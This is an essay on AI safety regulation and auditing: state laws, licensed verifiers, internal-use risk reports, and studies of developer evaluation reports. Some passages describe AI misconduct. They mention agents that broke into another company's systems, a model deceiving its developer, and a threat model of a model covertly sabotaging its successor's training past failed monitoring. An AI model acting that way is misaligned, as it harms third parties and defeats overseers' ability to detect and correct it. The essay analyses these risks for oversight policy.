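SB 53 also limits one version of the marginal-risk argument. A developer can disregard the danger from information that people could get in a similar form from another source, such as a textbook, but not if the only other sources are foundation models, such as a rival's chatbot.

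Developers have 15 days to report a critical incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that the bar for reporting is high. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Agents that break into another company's systems and steal data could therefore fall outside the rule. Agents did break into other companies' systems in 2026, and OpenAI asked for an amendment after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for such conduct during training and evaluation.

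*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 was broadly meant to address this problem by making companies produce evidence that can guide later laws. Lawmakers trusted the companies to design their own risk management and gave public bodies some power to check their claims.

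California still has to decide which companies to cover, how much detail to expect in a framework and how officials should sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues also think the state needs more capacity to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research. They disclose that, since working on the report, one of them has joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' filings.

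The choice about detail most directly affects thresholds. If officials expected every framework to give a baseline year, a margin for error and a value that triggers action, readers could check far more than they can now, without the state having to decide how much risk is acceptable. But officials may lack the power to require this. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make rules about the law's definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) notes that in the final version the Department of Technology only recommends changes for the legislature to make.

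New York's RAISE Act is worded substantially the same on these points, according to Delaney and colleagues, so one set of documents could largely serve both states. A federal law could still displace both states' laws. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that discourages state regulation of AI, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes it as part of an effort to set a uniform national policy.

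### Who may audit, and against what?

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had included third-party audits in an earlier bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and SB 53 left the audits out. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors, although California still doesn't require anyone to hire one.

SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets them charge market rates but forbids payment that depends on their findings. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the exact meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as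 a mitigating factor. If so, developers will have a reason to order an audit, and perhaps to look for a lenient one.

An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish both minimum and more advanced safety standards for audits, according to a July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly. Under the enacted law, a state agency decides which auditors qualify, and the auditors propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. The agency must consider existing standards, but it mainly judges the auditor.

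AB 1405 covers audits of the controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. From 2029 only registered auditors may offer them. Mondaq lists what their reports must contain:

- the scope, objectives and limitations of the audit
- the results, with supporting documents
- remedies for any deficiencies
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards
- a signed statement that the audit complied with the law.

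This overlaps with the audit card, but the auditor gives the report to the client, so the public may never see it. The item about *internal* safety standards also makes the company's own rules the benchmark.

The legislature also relaxed the rule on jobs. The bill versions on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that one draft barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit.

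Newsom then brought some of the deadlines forward. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the criteria for verification organisations and 1 December 2027 for key work on the registry of auditors.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for keeping and publishing the results. Developers must also publish a safety framework and update it annually, as in California. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the bill's wording.

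Suppose a developer's framework promises "expert red-teaming before each release", and an Illinois auditor finds that two experts spent three hours on the latest model. The auditor would correctly conclude that the developer kept its promise, and the developer could truthfully advertise a clean audit. The audit would be useful because it would catch a company that skipped red-teaming altogether, but someone would still have to decide whether three hours was enough. None of the summaries of these laws mentions an assurance level, so a reader may not learn how thoroughly the auditor checked.

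The White House accord is even weaker. Its signatories agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls, agree to a narrow scope and then issue a favourable report on its own work. This gap is real, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

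### Risks from models that only staff can use

Developers often use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced it on 7 April. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a confidential summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. A 42-day period can easily fall between two summaries.

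Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to specify what these reports should contain, because the laws leave developers much discretion. They propose keeping the quarterly report as a backstop and requiring a new one within 14 days of any change that seriously undermines the previous argument for safety. If Mythos Preview had seriously undermined that argument on its first day, Anthropic's new report would have been due by about 10 March.

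The guide covers two dangers, a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals one. For each, the developer should give evidence about means, motive and opportunity. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the skill to sabotage its successor's training unnoticed, a 5% chance that it is inclined to, and a 10% chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. If the three are independent, the combined risk is 0.1%. If the next model certainly has the skill, the risk rises to 0.5% with the other two chances unchanged. Delaney and colleagues therefore expect the argument that a model lacks the ability to cause harm to be the first to fail. They think evidence about motive will matter most in the long run, although it is hard to get because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims.

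The guide's most distinctive requirement is that developers present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions. Nuclear and aviation engineers already do this to find gaps in their evidence. If Anthropic had done so in its February report, it might have found the flaw in the staff survey's answer options before METR did.

A company can defeat the purpose by choosing an objection it knows how to answer. People who believe a conclusion may also fail to see what is wrong with it. It would be better for a dissenting employee or an outside reviewer to write the counterargument, and for the company to reply underneath. Readers could then compare the counterargument with what critics have already published and check whether it includes the hardest objection.

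Delaney and colleagues also want developers to explain why they left out any type of evidence on the guide's list, because readers can't otherwise tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Details about how a company monitors its staff would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since a dishonest employee could use them. That exception seems justified, because a description of which employee logs the company checks would be much more useful to a thief than to the public.

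The guide's standard for acceptable risk is more doubtful. A developer would have to argue that internal use adds no meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools already create. This baseline changes over time, like those in Meta's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. It is also in tension with SB 53, which doesn't let developers discount information just because another model provides it.

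### Should licensed companies verify a public standard?

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023 that governments take over choosing the standard but leave the checking to private bodies. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, supports a similar plan. Fathom had a direct part in California's law, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists it as the bill's source.

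Scholl criticises Fathom's plan in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. As Scholl describes it, the government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes and licenses verification organisations. Developers that choose to take part must get a certificate from one of these organisations, and in return they receive partial protection from lawsuits. A verification organisation that fails to secure the outcomes can lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark's version also lets the private regulators penalise developers, a power that Scholl says is missing from Fathom's.

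The plan is attractive because elected politicians would make the value judgement and experts would do the measurement. A legislature could decide that releasing a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, and specialists could work out whether a given model stays below that limit. In Freedman's words, this would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

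Scholl calls such insulation fanciful. He argues that vaccines are safe, yet the facts haven't protected them from politics. His example shows that a sound test result won't end a political fight. But drug regulators still needed the vaccine trials, so the example is a weak reason to let the same people set the limit and do the measuring.

A better argument for Scholl's conclusion is that measuring a risk also involves value judgements. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a recent state proposal under which licensed organisations would turn public standards into test procedures. Suppose the standard is that safeguards must stop novices from getting serious help with a biological weapon. One organisation gives its testers two hours and counts only complete instructions as serious help. Another gives them 200 hours and counts any answer that would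 save a novice a month of work. The same model could pass the first test and fail the second, so the organisation running the test would decide what the legislature's standard meant.

Defenders of the plan can reply that the separation doesn't have to be perfect. The state could fix the choices that most affect the verdict, such as the attacker's skill and budget, the hours of testing and how to count doubtful answers, and require verifiers to publish the rest. Politicians would then make more technical decisions than Freedman seems to want, but this would still be a clear improvement on the present arrangement, in which the developer makes nearly all of these choices and also sets the limit.

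Scholl also objects on financial grounds, expecting AI verifiers to offer the minimum that the government demands, as quickly and cheaply as they can. The precedent is credit rating before the 2008 crash, when banks packaged loans and paid government-certified agencies to rate the packages. If an agency employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor, so a strict agency lost business at once. Any penalty for being lenient came about a decade later and was never large enough to threaten a firm's survival.

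SB 813's ban on payment for results wouldn't prevent this. A strict verifier would still collect its full fee but might never work for that client again. Rif Saurous of METR, which doesn't even charge fees, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports.

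Buyers of AI may push less for strict safety standards than buyers of buildings. People who buy a building usually want it to meet a strict fire code, because they would be inside during a fire. AI customers have little reason to demand strict verification, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought anything. Scholl thinks some customers would see a lenient verifier as a sign that the developer cares about features.

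The best reply is to stop developers from choosing their verifier. Suppose there are five verifiers, and four of them would fail a certain model. A developer that knows this will choose the fifth and pass. If the state assigns a verifier at random, its chance of passing falls to 20%. If the developer can try once more and the state again draws from all five, the chance rises to 36%, so the rules would also have to limit second attempts or make every result public. Hadfield was one of four experts who advised California on the recommendations it released in November 2026. According to CalMatters, these include revocable licences for verifiers and a suggestion that the state consider assigning the evaluations itself.

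Scholl objects that random assignment removes the competition that was supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. But verifiers could still compete for the state's approval. The state could plant known weaknesses in a few test models, as Kaur proposes for red teams, and send more work to the organisations that find them. It would need technical staff capable of building those tests, so it couldn't leave all the expertise to private bodies.

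The threat of losing a licence is a weaker deterrent when the harm is rare. Suppose a lax verifier certifies models that together carry a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, 100 times the legal limit in the example above. Over five years, there is a 95% chance that no catastrophe happens (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95), so officials who looked only at outcomes would probably renew its licence. If a catastrophe did happen, revoking the licence would come too late to prevent it. So for dangers like this, officials have to judge how well a verifier tests.

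Scholl doesn't offer an alternative. His comparison shows how licensed verifiers could fail, but developers that judge their own models have an even stronger interest in a favourable verdict than an agency they hire. The danger he names in his title is still serious, because a certificate could lead legislators and the public to believe the problem has been dealt with, and so delay the stricter rules that would make the certificate meaningful.

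California's November recommendations come closest to letting government set the standard. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that they would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. Verifiers would give regulators unredacted findings, so officials could read the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report, even if the public couldn't. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours.

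All of this needs legislation, which legislators could introduce from 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and the power to shut down dangerous models. The pledge CalMatters quotes doesn't cover standards or audits, and the governor's announcement of the recommendations doesn't specify what level of risk the state would consider too high.

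## How well do published reports meet these standards, and do they change decisions?

Because the laws leave developers so much discretion, readers depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Four studies have scored those publications, and all found large gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM. Staufer and colleagues checked evaluation reports against their audit card, and Reuel and colleagues ran their Evaluation Cards software over a large collection of published test results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded companies on how much they disclose about their main model, from its training data to its effects on the economy.

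| Study | Sample | Scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | Three model reports from spring 2025 | Each chemical or biological benchmark meets, partly meets or fails each STREAM criterion | The best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria |
| Staufer and colleagues | 20 evaluation reports, 2023 to 2025 | 0 to 2 on each of nine components | Average of 0.86 |
| Reuel and colleagues | 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks | Software looks for the details needed to repeat or interpret a test | 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one basic setting |
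| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies | 100 indicators of disclosure | Average of 40.69 out of 100 |

The studies are less independent than they look. Reed and his co-authors helped write STREAM, Anka Reuel worked on both kinds of card, and Kevin Klyman worked on both the index and Evaluation Cards. For the most part, the people who designed the forms also scored reports against them, and they may want more detail than other readers need.

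### Three reports against STREAM

Reed and colleagues chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published too little to compare. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and all three authors settled their differences. The companies' safety teams could object before the scores became final.

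STREAM has 23 criteria, counting each set of alternatives once. Sixteen were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which include giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have changed the conclusion. Gemini's report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one test. OpenAI's report varied by test, at least partly meeting 11 of 20 criteria for one and 8 of 22 for another.

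All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores show what developers disclosed unprompted, not whether they broke a rule. The reports are also about a year and a half old. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but didn't measure this.

Developers could come closer to meeting these standards by copying one another's reporting. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its result, but it left out human scores, which the other two included.

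### What is most often missing

Reports usually state what the testers tested and roughly how. In the audit-card study, scope averaged 1.25 out of 2 and methodology 1.15, far above the scores for access and process integrity. Twelve of the 20 reports described the auditors' expertise, but only three gave their background. Only seven disclosed anything about the auditors' access or resources. None gave a condition under which its findings would expire.

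One likely reason for these gaps is that few laws, norms or company policies call for the information. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 of them. Only two called for reports to disclose the auditors' access and resources, and eight called for information about process integrity.

Reuel and colleagues found that about 94% of the combinations they checked lacked the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and about 96% lacked the limit on answer length. These gaps are compatible with the fairly good score for methodology because the two studies used different standards. A general description of the method earns a point on the audit card, but someone who wants to repeat a test needs the exact settings.

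The software's figures probably understate how much is documented. If a developer gave the temperature in an appendix and nobody entered it in the database, the software would presumably count it as missing. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that the software checks for, but this partly reflects the limits of the database. The software had found a matching description for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so a typical benchmark had none.

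Stronger evidence comes from 180 pairs of models and benchmarks in the same collection for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The outsiders' entries included only 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' included none, although developers know the settings best.

Readers can seldom fill these gaps from a second source, because only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of those their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. Chance could explain some of these differences, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error and a test of 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether scores differ because of chance or method.

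System cards also rely heavily on developers' own tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classifies 68% of them as internal. The same few outside evaluators appear across different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate.

The studies agree that, in general, scores and topics are easy to find in published reports, but the exact test conditions, the terms on which outside evaluators worked and the evidence that would have changed a verdict are not.

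### Has reporting got worse?

The main evidence for a decline is the transparency index, whose average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025 (given as 40 in Wan and colleagues' summary and 41 on the index's website). The 2024 and 2025 editions measured different things, so their averages are not directly comparable. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared.

The index team rewrote the 100 indicators for 2025, making several of them stricter and adding topics such as how companies monitor their models after release. Stanford University (2025) cautioned that, under the new criteria, a company that disclosed exactly the same information in both years could have lost points.

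Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also added four companies to the sample: DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The 13 companies scored about 529 points in total, so the average without these four would be (529 − 86) / 9, or about 49. Adding them therefore explains roughly half of the fall. Five companies from 2024 had also left the index, which makes the two averages even harder to compare.

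Finally, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report for the index fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. In 2024 every company in the index filled in a report, and these reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025 the index team had to collect the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral. A company that stops submitting a report can therefore lose points even if it removes nothing from its website.

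Some companies did disclose less, so changes in the criteria cannot explain the whole decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between 2 and 6. Readers also lose from the drop in participation, because the 2024 reports gave them a great deal of new information.

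The index is also a poor measure of safety reporting, because only 14 of its 100 indicators are in the groups on capabilities, risks and safeguards. A company could publish a much better risk report and still score lower because it disclosed less than before about its training data. Wan and colleagues find, much as the other studies do, that companies usually publish test results but often give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them, and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

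Other evidence is mixed. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examines 186 reports that developers published at release. It finds that they cover social effects sparsely and often superficially, and that coverage of environmental impact is declining. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, adds that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-makers.

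Reporting on what goes into a model has probably got worse, while reporting on dangerous abilities has probably become more detailed. To be confident of the second point, someone would have to score the same companies' safety reports on the same criteria in two different years.

### When the company decides whether the rule applies

New York's bias-audit law for hiring software is an earlier example of compulsory reporting in which each company decides whether it is covered. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to job applicants from 13.

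Only 18 of the 391 employers published audits, but outsiders can't tell how many of the rest broke the law. The law covers only certain kinds of automated software, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs qualifies. If 30 of the 391 used covered software, 18 audits would mean 60% compliance. If 300 did, it would be 6%. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of a report doesn't show whether an employer broke the law.

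Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The software may have been mostly fair by that measure, or employers with low ratios may not have published them, since an employer that got a ratio of 0.6 had a strong reason to decide that the law didn't cover its software. The published ratios are therefore weak evidence about software without a published audit.

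Anthropic's rule on compulsory external review has the same weakness. A simple remedy in both cases is to make the company publish a short statement of its reasons when it concludes that the duty doesn't apply, so that outsiders can dispute them. An employer would have to write, for example, that its software ranks applicants but that a manager reads every application.

### Do checklists reward form over substance?

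Critics of checklists argue that a developer can fill in every field and still run a bad test. Under STREAM or the audit card, a company with weak tests and a good technical writer could outscore one with strong tests and a short report. Staufer and colleagues concede that the extra reporting may be hard for small organisations and in urgent evaluations, where it could take time away from testing. They also concede that outsiders will struggle to verify what auditors disclose.

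But readers can't judge the substance of a test without these details, as OpenAI's report on o3 shows. On the virology test, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that the new model was no more capable. But OpenAI had used an easier format with one right answer per question, and both models may have been near the highest score possible in that format. When SecureBio, which created the test, later required the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed the format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method. However, OpenAI didn't explain how the easier format might affect the comparison, so most readers would have had no reason to doubt it.

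Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report has a similar gap. It compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see progress but not how dangerous the model might be. Reed and colleagues added published human scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of that test.

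These examples answer the objection for fields that could change a reader's conclusion, but they give weaker support for adding the fields into a total score. Suppose one report meets 15 STREAM criteria but omits the human baseline and the elicitation details, while another meets only eight but includes both. The second could easily be more useful despite its lower score. Researchers who grade reports should therefore publish the result for each criterion, as Reed and colleagues did, and readers should check those results before comparing totals.

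A company can also hide a bad test more easily in a vague report than in a complete one, so the objection justifies choosing fields carefully and checking some of the answers, but not abandoning the forms.

Rankings may give companies only a limited incentive to improve. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

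### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

Even a complete and accurate report achieves little if nobody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, is a systematic attempt to find out how often companies act on such reports. Its first author, Stephen Casper, also co-wrote the audit-card paper.

Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The team judged that 211 of these findings were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk.

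For each of the 179 findings, the team looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. The team found no such response in 154 cases (86%). It also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and that only one of these led to binding action.

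The 86% can include problems that companies fixed without crediting the evaluator, so it is not the share of findings they ignored. For example, if a developer blocks a reported jailbreak but the release notes mention only "improved robustness", the case counts as lacking a response. If companies had fixed half of the 154 problems this way, they would have responded to 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The public record doesn't show whether the true figure is closer to 14% or 57%. Companies are largely responsible for that, because they could credit the evaluator in a single sentence.

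Findings that lead to fixes before a release are especially hard to count. Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before a developer decides whether to release a model. When the cycle works, the public may never see the fault. Visible findings are therefore disproportionately those that nobody fixed, which makes companies look less responsive than they are.

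Other gaps in the record could make companies look better than they are. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the exit clause in some agreements with outside assessors lets a developer keep adverse findings from the public, so that readers learn only that a review took place. A suppressed finding can't be among the 1,120, and a developer would have most reason to suppress one it didn't intend to act on. The paper also points out that METR's report on four developers left out some supporting context without marking each omission.

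The best-documented changes in 2026 are to the wording of reports. For example, METR's criticism led Anthropic to correct how it had described its staff survey. These corrections matter to readers, but they would probably not count as responses in the Belfer study, because they changed no model or safeguard. Anthropic's declaration about its automated-research threshold came in November, the same month as METR's review, but the timing alone doesn't show that METR's finding caused it.

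Clear public evidence that an outside evaluation delayed a release in 2026 is harder to find. Developers have little reason to announce such a delay, since it would mean admitting that their own tests had missed something, and the evaluator may be bound by confidentiality. The lack of known cases is therefore only modest evidence that outside findings don't affect release dates.

Officials may not read the reports closely either. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that policymakers lack the time and technical background to do more than skim evaluation reports, and that auditors use them more. That fits the Belfer team's single case of binding action. It also suggests that a report meant to influence officials should open by stating plainly what the evaluators found and what they think the developer should do about it.

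The Belfer team compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up would make companies act more consistently. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes one possible procedure for licensed verifiers. A company would have to document what it did about a finding and why, and send this record to the verifier and the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check that the repair had not caused related problems elsewhere.

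Under this proposal, the company and the oversight body would receive the full findings, so officials could see whether a company had ignored a warning even if the public could not. Developers could adopt a public version without waiting for a law. For each serious finding from an outside evaluator, they could publish the date they received it, what they changed, and whether the evaluator could still reproduce the problem. A developer that changed nothing could say so and explain why. Researchers could then distinguish the findings that companies rejected from those they fixed without saying so, which the Belfer team could not do.
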